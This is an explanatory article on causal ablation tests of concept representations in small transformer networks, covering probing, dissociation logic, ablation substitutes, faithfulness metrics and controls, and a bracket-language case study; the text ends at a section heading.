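# Causal ablation tests of concept representations in small transformer networks

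## Reading a concept from a network and showing that the network uses it

A causal ablation test removes one part of a trained neural network's internal activity and measures how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, use these tests to find out whether a network relies on a concept they have located inside it, such as how deeply a bracket is nested or whether the subject of a sentence is singular. In this field, "lesion" means the same thing as "ablation". Locating a concept is usually easier than showing that the network uses it. A network's activity contains much information that has no effect on the output, and ablation is a way to identify the information that does.

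### How a transformer arrives at its next token

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "A report about the Impressionists", after which a model should assign a higher probability to "has" than to "have", even though the noun right before the verb is plural.

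The network first looks up each input token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer adds to the stream through its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads carry information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the stream vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. Unless some head carries information from "report" to the last position, that position has no information about the subject of the verb. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a simple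 nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's original size. The numbers this function produces are the activations of the neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the MLP adds to the stream.

After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

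All this adding is what makes the architecture convenient for ablation. At the end of the network the stream equals

token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

and, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, each term makes its own contribution to the score for "has". A researcher can drop one term from the sum and let the rest of the network run. The terms do depend on one another, since later layers compute their outputs from a stream that earlier layers have already added to, so dropping an early term changes much of what follows.

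Researchers often draw a network's computation as a graph. Each node is a component, such as an attention head or a neuron, and each edge carries one node's output to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subset of these nodes and edges that together contribute to a particular behaviour.

The small transformers in these experiments range from about 15,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the 124 million of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Even GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current commercial models.

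### Decodable information

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts. "The subject is singular" is one example. In experiments, a concept representation is a part of the network's activity from which a researcher can read the concept's value on new inputs, and which the researcher can then remove or alter. It may be a handful of neurons or the output of one attention head. Often it is a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed vector along which the stream's position tracks the concept.

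Researchers usually find such a representation with a probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from activations. To build one for the subject's number, they run the network on many sentences, record the stream vector h at some layer, label each sentence singular or plural, and fit a linear function Wh + b that predicts the label. If the probe does well on held-out sentences, the concept is decodable at that layer. A powerful enough probe can score well by memorising, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity.

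High selectivity does not show that the network uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a tiny constructed network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their weights to the output are 0, 1 and 0. Given the digits 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read i + j from this network without error, even though the network does not compute the total by first adding i and j and then adding k. If the unit that holds i + j is set to zero, or to a million, the output is still 6.

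Geiger and colleagues chose those weights by hand, but probes can also recover properties that a trained network doesn't need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a linguistic property, such as the verb's tense or the subject's number, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

A network can also use a concept that probes read poorly, so a low probe score does not show that the concept is unused. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as a language model processes tokens, to count between one and ten objects. In the final layers, linear probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image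 with a different count did not change the answer. This type of vision transformer takes its answer from a separate classification token, so the object patches cannot affect the output once attention has stopped copying from them to that token. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on the same patches, but the replacement could change the answer from 2 to 1.

### The criterion for causal use

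To show that a network uses a concept, a researcher removes the concept's representation and checks that the outputs that depend on it get worse while the others stay the same. For example, a model that has lost the subject's number should guess between "has" and "have" but still produce the right tense and a word that suits the topic. Checking the other outputs matters because deleting half of the network would also make it get "has" wrong, along with everything else.

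*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) quantifies that requirement. For a task A, the researchers measure how far accuracy on A falls when they remove A's own circuit, then subtract the average fall on A when they remove the other tasks' circuits. If the difference is near zero, A's circuit has no special importance for A, even if removing it greatly reduces accuracy.

An ablation test assumes that the removal worked. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) says in its review of earlier research that the removal must be complete, leaving none of the target concept behind, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. Real methods, which range from setting a signal to zero to replacing it with its value from another input, fall short of both conditions to some degree. If the output does not change, the network may still use the information, because, as Barez and colleagues point out,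 a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour. If the output does change, the removal may have damaged something besides the concept or put the network into a state that never arose in training. For that reason, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats a lesion result as a stress test rather than as direct evidence of a component's normal function.

### Single and double dissociation

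Neurologists worked out this style of reasoning on damaged brains. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked how one could show that the impaired visual discrimination found after lesions to both temporal lobes is a specifically visual deficit. If the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, the result is a single dissociation, in which a lesion impairs one function and spares another. According to Davies in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Teuber worried that visual discrimination might merely be more vulnerable to temporal lesions than touch is. Damasceno makes the more general point in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (2010) that one task may simply be easier than the other.

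The psychologist Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show how large this effect can be. He reported in 1930 that damage to any part of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze if the lesion covered more than 15% of the cortex. The habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. A researcher who had made one lesion of 30% and tested both mazes might have wrongly concluded that the damaged area was specialized for complex mazes. The same mistake is possible with a language model. Verb agreement with a distant subject is hard, and many kinds of unrelated damage might disrupt it while leaving easier predictions intact.

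Teuber proposed looking for a second lesion, in a different place, that does the reverse, impairing touch but sparing vision. Together, the two lesions show a double dissociation. Caplan's encyclopedia entry, also called *Double Dissociation* (2018), gives a simplified version of the textbook example, in which Broca's area is for producing language and Wernicke's area is for understanding it. A double dissociation is stronger evidence because difficulty alone cannot explain it, since touch would have to be both easier and harder than vision.

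Teuber wrote that double dissociation was "needed for conclusive proof", but that claim has not held up. Davies argues that double dissociation supports separate components only insofar as they are the best available explanation of the pattern, and he says neural network models of cognition have widened the range of rival explanations. Double dissociation is still a good reason to prefer one account of a system to another.

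The same logic applies to artificial networks with little change. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) states it for subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activity: removing subspace A should selectively impair one task, and removing subspace B the other. The evidence from networks is better in one respect, because a researcher can remove each subspace from a separate copy of the same trained network. Neuropsychologists compare different patients, so they have to assume that the patients' brains were organised the same way before the injuries. They also assume that the undamaged parts keep working as before, and copying a network does not guarantee that.

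### The "is causal" test

Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), applied the criterion with explicit pass marks, and every network they tried failed. They turned several of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for something to count as a concept into unit tests, a programmer's term for small pass-or-fail checks. The "is causal" test covers Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes of a system's behavior.

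The data were synthetic images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks, three pretrained and two started from random weights. Only one was a transformer, and none produced text. A linear classifier on top of each network predicted the class, and separate linear probes detected the layout, shape and stroke.

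Lovering and Pavlick removed concepts with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier for a concept such as layout and deletes the direction the classifier uses. INLP can repeat this process on what remains, but the reported results come from a single round. After layout is removed, the naming classifier should still distinguish a dax from a blick, which differ in shape, but not a dax from a "slup", which differ in layout. A network passed the test for a dimension if removing that dimension reduced accuracy on it to chance (33% for layout or shape, 50% for stroke) while accuracy on the other dimensions stayed above 75%, a threshold Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge is arbitrary. A network that passed for all three dimensions would have shown double dissociations, since removing layout would spare shape and removing shape would spare layout.

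In all five networks, accuracy on the removed dimension stayed far above chance. Further rounds of INLP lowered it, but they also lowered accuracy on the other dimensions, so they did not fix the test.

By the probes' measure, the same removal had seemed to work. After layout was deleted, the layout probe was near chance or below it, and the probes for shape and stroke mostly kept working. But the naming classifier was still getting layout from somewhere, which the probe results alone would not have shown. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "dax" as a symbol in its own right, alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and that the naming classifier uses only the composite symbol. They then looked for evidence that the simple concepts form in early layers and produce the composite in later ones. The concepts did appear in that order on average, but on individual images the probes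 and the class predictions mostly made different mistakes until the final layer.

Another explanation fits the result at least as well. One round of INLP removes only the most salient direction, so the naming classifier may have used remaining traces of layout. Lovering and Pavlick say they cannot tell whether the flaw is in the representation or in the removal, and that newer methods might give a different answer. Their result is weak evidence about whether networks use concepts, but much better evidence that removing a concept until a probe can no longer detect it can leave the behaviour unchanged.

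### Why the networks are small

The main attraction of small networks trained on artificial tasks is that researchers know the right answer in advance, which makes such ambiguities easier to resolve. Lovering and Pavlick chose synthetic images to guarantee that they were testing for the correct structure. If a network's task is to judge whether brackets match, the researcher can calculate the nesting depth at every position, and the rules of the task make that depth relevant to the answer. For ordinary English text, nobody has a complete list of the variables that a good prediction of the next word depends on.

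Researchers can also test small networks more thoroughly than large ones. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic analysis can scale poorly, partly because large models may spread a computation over many components. Redundancy adds to the work because removing one of two copies of a concept may have no effect, so researchers have to remove components in pairs to find them. A network with 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs of neurons, while GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and about 680 million pairs, not counting attention heads or groups of three. In the smallest networks, researchers can cut each connection in turn and check the effect on every relevant input.

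Small networks also take little compute to retrain. Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and a different seed can lead to a different internal arrangement with the same accuracy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports results from five small transformers trained separately on one recall task, in which a marker indicates which of two formats a query is in. In four of them, ablation made the network treat every query as if it were in the same format, regardless of the marker. The fifth did not show this clean collapse. With only one training run, the researchers could have reported the collapse as a general fact about the task or missed it altogether.

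## How a connection is cut and how the damage is measured

An ablation experiment begins with a candidate sub-network, a subset of the network's parts or weights that may do one identifiable job. The researcher removes either the candidate or everything else, then compares the output with that of the intact network. There are several reasonable ways to remove parts and to compare outputs, and they often give different results.

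### Finding a candidate

Researchers have traced some circuits by hand, but search algorithms can propose candidates automatically. The most direct method, ACDC (automated circuit discovery; Conmy et al., 2023), tests edges one at a time. It starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output, cutting each edge in turn and measuring the increase in loss, defined here as the distance between the cut network's output and the full network's. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays out for the rest of the search. A higher threshold produces a smaller circuit.

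This search gets slower as the number of edges grows. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger, has 3.88 million, according to Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. The result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If two edges carry copies of the same signal, the one tested first looks dispensable, and the other then looks essential.

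Mask learning handles all the edges together. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, called its mask, and the receiving component gets

z × (the sender's normal output) + (1 − z) × (a substitute signal).

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 cuts it. The network's own weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of edges kept).

The constant λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and size. When λ is large, an edge remains only if cutting it would do a lot of damage.

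The number of edges kept, known as the L0 penalty, changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot work on it directly. Bhaskar and colleagues use a standard solution, which is to draw each mask at random from an adjustable distribution that runs from −0.1 to 1.1 and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Masks can then be exactly 0 or 1, while the expected number of edges still changes smoothly. After training, they apply a cutoff such as 0.5 to decide which edges to keep. Instead of fixing λ, they adjust the penalty during training to reach a target size. On a task that involves choosing between two names, their circuits in GPT-2 small matched the full model as well as the next-best method's did, with 2.65 times fewer edges.

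Masks can also cover neurons or individual weights. Gao and colleagues use a version of the method, described in a later section, on weight-sparse models. The objective can vary too. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) looks for a sparse mask over one component that makes its outputs fall into groups according to a hypothesised variable. If a simple classifier can read the variable from those outputs on new inputs, the researchers invert the mask, which removes only the sub-network it had selected, and check how the model's behaviour changes.

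When the candidate is a direction in the residual stream, the researcher can get it from a probe or compute it from average activations. For grammatical number, subtracting the average activation for plural subjects from the average for singular subjects gives a direction.

Any of these searches can fit quirks of the examples it runs on. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier studies evaluated their circuits on the same examples they had used to find them. They split their own data into separate training, validation and test sets.

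### Making the cut

Suppose a component A has output a, and two later components, B and C, read the streams h_B and h_C, which both include a as a term. Let s be the substitute signal.

| Target of the cut | Effect |
|---|---|
| Node A | B reads h_B − a + s, and C reads h_C − a + s |
| Edge from A to B | B reads h_B − a + s, while C still gets the original a |
| Weight w, which multiplies an incoming signal x | w × x becomes 0 |
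| Direction, or set of directions, with projection P | h becomes h' = h − Ph |
| Attention link with score e | e becomes −∞ before the softmax |

Cutting a node changes the input of every component that reads from it, so the measured damage combines the effects of many pathways. Cutting an edge directly changes the input of only one of those components, although the change can still spread to later ones. Edge cuts are harder to program because the residual stream is a single running sum, and the component at the cut edge must receive a different version of it than the others do. Bhaskar and colleagues solve this by storing every component's output separately and summing the outputs for each receiving component, which takes more memory.

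Setting a weight w to zero removes its contribution on every input and at every position. The researcher can keep the average contribution by adding the original w times the average of x to the receiver's bias, the constant that the receiver adds to its inputs.

For a single direction, let v be a vector of length 1. Then Ph = (v · h)v is the part of h that lies along v, and h' = h − Ph removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), h' is (0, 4). For several perpendicular directions, Ph is the sum of the parts along each one, and the rank of P is the number of directions. Subtracting Ph sets the signal along each direction to zero. The formula h' = h − P(h − μ), where μ is the average activation, sets it to its average instead.

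Attention links need more care because the softmax makes the positions compete. A head gives position k the weight

exp(e_k) / (sum of exp(e) over all positions it can attend to).

Suppose the scores for three positions are 5, 0 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. Changing the first score to 0 still leaves the link to the first position with a third of the attention, because exp(0) is 1, the same as for the other two positions. Changing the score to minus infinity makes its exponential 0, so the link gets no attention and the other two positions get half each. Language models already use a mask that sets scores to minus infinity to stop a position from attending to later tokens. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) performs attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another, by adding entries to that mask.

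Knockout also changes the links it leaves in place. *WISH* (2026) shows that if the blocked links had a combined weight of R, each remaining weight is divided by 1 − R. In the example, this multiplies the other two weights by about 75. The head now sends the receiver large amounts of information that normally barely reaches it, and some of the damage may come from that rather than from the missing link.

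Information can also get around a blocked link. If position 3 cannot attend to position 1, it may still attend to position 2, which copied position 1's information in an earlier layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), a study of a small model trained on a symbolic reasoning task, therefore blocks the links in the last two layers together, and *Instruction Anchor* usually blocks three neighbouring layers across all heads.

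### Choosing a substitute

Suppose a network has to complete "Mary is a great friend, isn't" with "she" or "he". One component outputs a number a, which is 2 for female names and −1 for male names. The log-odds of "she" over "he", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are a + 0.5. If the data contain equal numbers of female and male names, ablating the component gives these results for a female name:

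| Substitute | Value of a | Log-odds | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Resample ablation, from a male name | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The network and the component are the same in every row, but the probability falls by about 0.2 under mean ablation and by more than 0.5 under resampling.

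Setting a to zero gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training, because a is never zero in this network. The mean depends on the data. If nine names in ten were female, the mean would be 1.7, and using it would lower the probability of "she" only from 0.92 to 0.90. The result of resampling depends on which other input supplies the value. A male name lowers the probability of "she" to 0.38, the same as the intact network's output for a male name, while another female name changes nothing. When the researcher picks the other input deliberately and predicts how the answer should change, the same operation is called an interchange intervention, which a later section covers.

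The methods also remove different information. Zero ablation deletes the entire signal, while mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the inputs. If every input in the dataset is a sentence that calls for a pronoun, the substituted signal still carries whatever the component contributes to choosing a pronoun over other words.

### Scoring the damage

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the top answer is right, is easy to understand but insensitive. In the example, mean ablation leaves "she" ahead of "he" for every female name, so accuracy on those names stays at 100% even though the log-odds drop from 2.5 to 1. Many studies therefore report the log-odds, usually called the logit difference. Others use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over the whole vocabulary, where p is a token's probability in the intact network and q its probability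 after the cut. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match, so it also reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and report the percentage of the intact network's logit difference that remains:

100 × (logit difference after ablation) / (logit difference in the intact network).

A circuit's score on such a measure is called its faithfulness score. In the pronoun example, the formula would give 20% for zero ablation, 40% for mean ablation and −20% for resampling.

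Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much these choices affect published circuits. They identified six decisions in an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the network into parts
- whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths
- what substitute to use
- whether to cut at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
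- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

In the seven earlier studies they reviewed, no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues mainly studied a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John buys flowers for someone, the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87%, where 100% means that the isolated circuit favours "Mary" as strongly as the whole model does. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by mean-ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues cut edges instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Resampling instead of mean ablation lowered the scores, as did ignoring the specified token positions, while calculating the mean from more prompts raised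 them.

The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed the percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, two prompts might have logit differences of 4 and 0.1 in the intact network and 3 and 1 after ablation. The averages are 2.05 and 2, which gives 98%, but the separate percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Individual prompts in the real data had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit did not behave like the model on many sentences, even though the average looked good.

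A second case shows why there may be no single correct setting. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation deletes the positions and breaks the program, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resampling from another input of the same length supplies the same positions, so the edge can be left out of the circuit. An earlier study used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and its three algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and had all three algorithms cut edges, every algorithm found the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. That conclusion is well supported for choices about what to hold constant,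 but it does less to justify big differences caused by the order of averaging, which mostly mean that the circuit is unreliable on individual prompts.

Mahale varied these choices together, running 15,840 combinations of settings on the same GPT-2 task, with every option taken from a published implementation. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. He described each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it sat mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement put the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common put it in late ones. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but only to 59%.

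Differences in circuit size account for much of this disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone disagreed 27% of the time. That is still high, but it is a fairer estimate of how often two analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is. Mahale studied one model and one task, so the rate may differ for others.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a rule for choosing the substitute. They start from the idea that a component's importance is the difference between the full model's performance and the best the model could do without that component. Their substitute is therefore the constant that does the least damage:

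a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss over the task's inputs, measured against the full model's predictions.

Replacing a component's value can cause both deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false or inconsistent information. When the pronoun network processes "Mary" with a value taken from "John", it loses the information that the name is female and also receives a signal that the name is male. Only the effect of deletion measures how much the network needed the component.

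In that example, a constant substitute gives every name the same probability of "she". The usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when that probability is 0.65, the average of the intact network's 0.92 and 0.38. The optimal constant is therefore about 0.12, rather than zero or the mean, 0.5.

Li and Janson prove that no substitute chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random substitute is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is an average of their losses and cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

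The extra damage is large in practice. On the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By this account, most of the damage that the older methods measured was disruption caused by the substitute.

There is no formula for a*, so researchers have to find it by gradient descent. The best value for one component also depends on which others they have cut, so ACDC would need a new optimisation for every edge it tests. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoids this by computing one vector per component in advance, starting from the mean and training for up to 1,000 steps.

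When researchers use optimal ablation on everything outside a circuit, they replace many components with constants. These constants carry no information about the particular input, but training can tune them to suit the task as a whole, so the circuit may score well partly because of them. Optimal ablation is the better measure of what one component contributes, but it can overstate how well a circuit works alone.

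### Controls

Cutting almost anything out of a network does some damage, so researchers need a baseline. The simplest is a random set of the same number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets. This test is easy to pass, since edges drawn at random may not form even one complete path from input to output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) builds its random circuits from complete paths, which makes the test harder to pass.

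Location also matters, because a head near the output may affect the answer more directly than one near the input. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, draw their random heads from the same layers as the heads they test. They used prompts made of repeated symbols to select eight attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small language model. They then removed those heads and tested how accurately the model identified which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the random heads.

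The equivalent control for directions is to remove the same number of random ones. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this control in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) for experiments with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Lovering and Pavlick later applied to image networks. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated part of that work in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) and showed how much the control can change a conclusion. They removed information about each word's grammatical role from BERT, a 2018 language model that uses the words on both sides of a position. Before the removal, BERT output the right word 94.1% of the time.

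| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing the concept | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Removing random directions from BERT's vectors does even more damage than removing the ones INLP finds for grammatical role, so the INLP result is not good evidence that BERT depends heavily on grammatical roles. The vectors in this version of BERT have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing. Mean projection, which removes directions between class averages, and LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could read, need to remove only 41 directions. With these methods, the estimated effect of grammatical role is roughly 7 to 15 points rather than 85.

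Even removing 41 random directions is an imperfect control. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so the random directions may carry far less of the signal than 41 directions that separate the classes. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues restore the concept by attaching the correct label to each damaged vector and retraining the layer that follows. In the replication, this raised accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only 87% after INLP, so INLP had removed other useful information too. Scores can exceed the original 94.1% because the model now has correct labels and extra training.

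Random controls don't show that a circuit is specific to its task, because the circuit may include components that the network needs for every task. Comparisons with unrelated tasks, like the one in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, address this problem.

Repeating an experiment with several seeds is useful only if the seed changes something relevant. Li and colleagues ran their search with five seeds, but three of their four prompt types were fixed, so every seed gave the same heads for those types. Mahale used seeds to select which prompts to analyze, and holding the seed constant reduced disagreement by only a tenth of a percentage point. Unlike the five-network recall experiment, neither study retrained its model, so neither shows whether another training run would produce the same circuit.

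The candidate still has an unfair advantage over the random sets because it was selected as the best of many. An algorithm that searches thousands of combinations and keeps the best will find one that looks good even if every difference is due to chance. Fresh test data help, and Li and colleagues add a selection-matched null, which repeats the whole search on data with no real effect to find.

In their symbol prompts, some sequences contain 150 copies of B and 50 of C, and others contain 50 and 150. The count effect is the difference this makes to the model's preference between two answer words. The search shortlists 192 of the model's 384 heads, reduces these to 48 by testing them individually, and then builds up a set of at most 12. For the null, Li and colleagues match each high-count prompt with a low-count prompt and swap the two labels with probability one half. They then rerun every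 stage of the search and score the winning heads. If c of N such runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

(1 + c) / (N + 1).

None of 99 runs did, so p = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 runs can give. Only the prompts with randomly ordered symbols had enough distinct pairs for the test.

This result shows that the search's finding was not just a product of noise. It is weaker evidence that these particular heads are special. The score measures how much of the count effect the heads remove or reproduce, so it can never be larger than the count effect. Random swapping tends to shrink that effect towards zero, so if the model responds strongly to the counts, even a mediocre set of heads might score higher than the swapped runs. The layer-matched comparison is more informative about whether these heads are special, and Li and colleagues say that the null does not establish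 a unique mechanism.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if removing everything else leaves the behaviour intact. Miller and colleagues list four ways to test a circuit with a normal prompt and an altered one that calls for a different answer.

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is responsible | Property |
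|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Replace the circuit's signals with those from the altered prompt | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Altered | Replace all other signals with those from the normal prompt | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |
| Normal | Replace all other signals with those from the altered prompt | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Altered | Replace the circuit's signals with those from the normal prompt | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |

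A head can be sufficient for a step without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number to the final position. If either head alone is enough for the later layers, each is sufficient for that step and neither is necessary. If the later layers require both heads to agree, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

A failed necessity test is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a part. Even without a spare copy, other components may compensate for the loss during the same run, an effect called self-repair that a later section discusses. The cut may also come after the network has used the information. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the beginnings of phrases from BERT's final layer with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information did not make BERT any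 worse at predicting words. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the final layer.

A successful necessity test shows that the behaviour depended on the part's signal, for those inputs and that substitute, but not what the signal represents. For example, if a head adds the same large vector on every input and later layers cannot work without it, zero ablation would make the head look vital, although its output contains no information about the input. Mean ablation would leave the constant vector in place and show no damage, so running both tests can expose this case.

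Sufficiency tests show that a circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated in a specified way. With mean or resample ablation, the rest of the network still provides everything that is constant across the prompts. Miller and colleagues note that a circuit for picking the right name may leave out the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Sufficiency also means little without a limit on circuit size, since the whole network is sufficient for everything it does. Even with a limit, a search can find a small circuit that performs the task in isolation through a mechanism that the full network hardly uses.

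The result of a sufficiency test also depends on the method. Replacing everything outside the circuit forces the information to travel through the circuit alone. Restoring the circuit's signals in a run on the altered prompt lets them spread through the rest of the network, which may then do much of the computation. Li and colleagues use restoration and state that it does not prove the heads they restore form a sufficient sub-network. For directions, Barez and colleagues similarly note that projecting one out tests the effect of losing the information, while replacing its value tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

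Shi and colleagues turned these ideas into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, and both passed the three strictest tests. The other four came from trained transformers, and none matched its full model closely enough to pass the strict sufficiency test, in which the circuit and the model should outperform each other equally often.

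The strict test of necessity requires that, once the circuit is removed, the model's performance on an example be statistically independent of the intact model's performance on it. Only one trained circuit passed, a small one for continuing repeated sequences. The circuit for indirect objects failed, as did one in GPT-2 small for choosing a year later than a given year. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little effect.

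The circuits did better against weaker standards. Removing any of the four did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, resampling the circuit did more damage than resampling the entire model. This can happen because resampling everything makes the model behave as it normally would on the altered prompt, while resampling only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, and the mixture can be worse than either. The pattern did not appear under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough on its own to judge the circuit's quality, especially when the substitute comes from another prompt.

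## Bracket matching in a two-layer transformer

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared several kinds of ablation in small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. They studied three variables that describe the nesting and concluded that the networks use only one of them. The rules of the task are fully known, so readers can check this conclusion against what the task requires. There is strong evidence that the networks use that variable, but much weaker evidence that they do not use the other two.

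### The Dyck language

The Dyck language is the set of bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and pairs never cross. The string "( [ ] )" belongs to it, and "( [ ) ]" does not. In Dyck-(k, m), k is the number of bracket types and m is the maximum nesting depth. The table shows the three variables for a string of eight brackets.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
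|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | [ | ] | { | [ | ] | } | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance back to the opening partner | – | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Most recent unclosed bracket | ( at 1 | [ at 2 | ( at 1 | { at 4 | [ at 5 | { at 4 | ( at 1 | none |

Depth is the number of brackets still open. The most recent unclosed bracket is the stack top, so called because a program can check a string by putting each opening bracket on top of a stack and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears.

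The networks predict the next token. After position 6, that token can be any opening bracket or "}", but not "]" or ")". The stack top alone determines which closing bracket is correct. In the strings that Sharma and colleagues generated, depth determines only whether the string may end, which requires a depth of 0, and whether the next token must be a closing bracket, which happens at the maximum depth.

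### What the networks contain

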